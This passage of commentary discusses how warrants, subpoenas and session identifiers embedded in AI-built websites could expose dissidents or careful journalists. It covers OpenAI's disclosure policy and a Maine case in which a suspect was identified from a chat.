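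Dissidents have to worry about lawful requests for their data as well as illegal ones. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant for prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. OpenAI says it discloses data only when doing so is consistent with international human rights norms, and that it may direct foreign governments to formal channels between states. This gives dissidents abroad some protection, but that protection depends on how OpenAI applies its policy.

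The usual reply is that the hosting and payment records that web hosts and AI providers ordinarily keep already identify people. The Maine case supports this, because HSI identified its suspect from remarks in a chat. If a fraudster pays for hosting with their own card, a session identifier gives the police little that they couldn't get from the host.

The reply is much weaker for somebody who has been careful. The journalist may have chosen a host that asks for no name and paid it in a way that is hard to trace, but paid for the AI account with a personal credit card. An identifier in the website might let somebody find that account with a single subpoena, when otherwise they would have to search the provider's logs for the website's text. The journalist therefore needs to know that the identifier is there and be able to turn it off, even though fraudsters will turn it off too.
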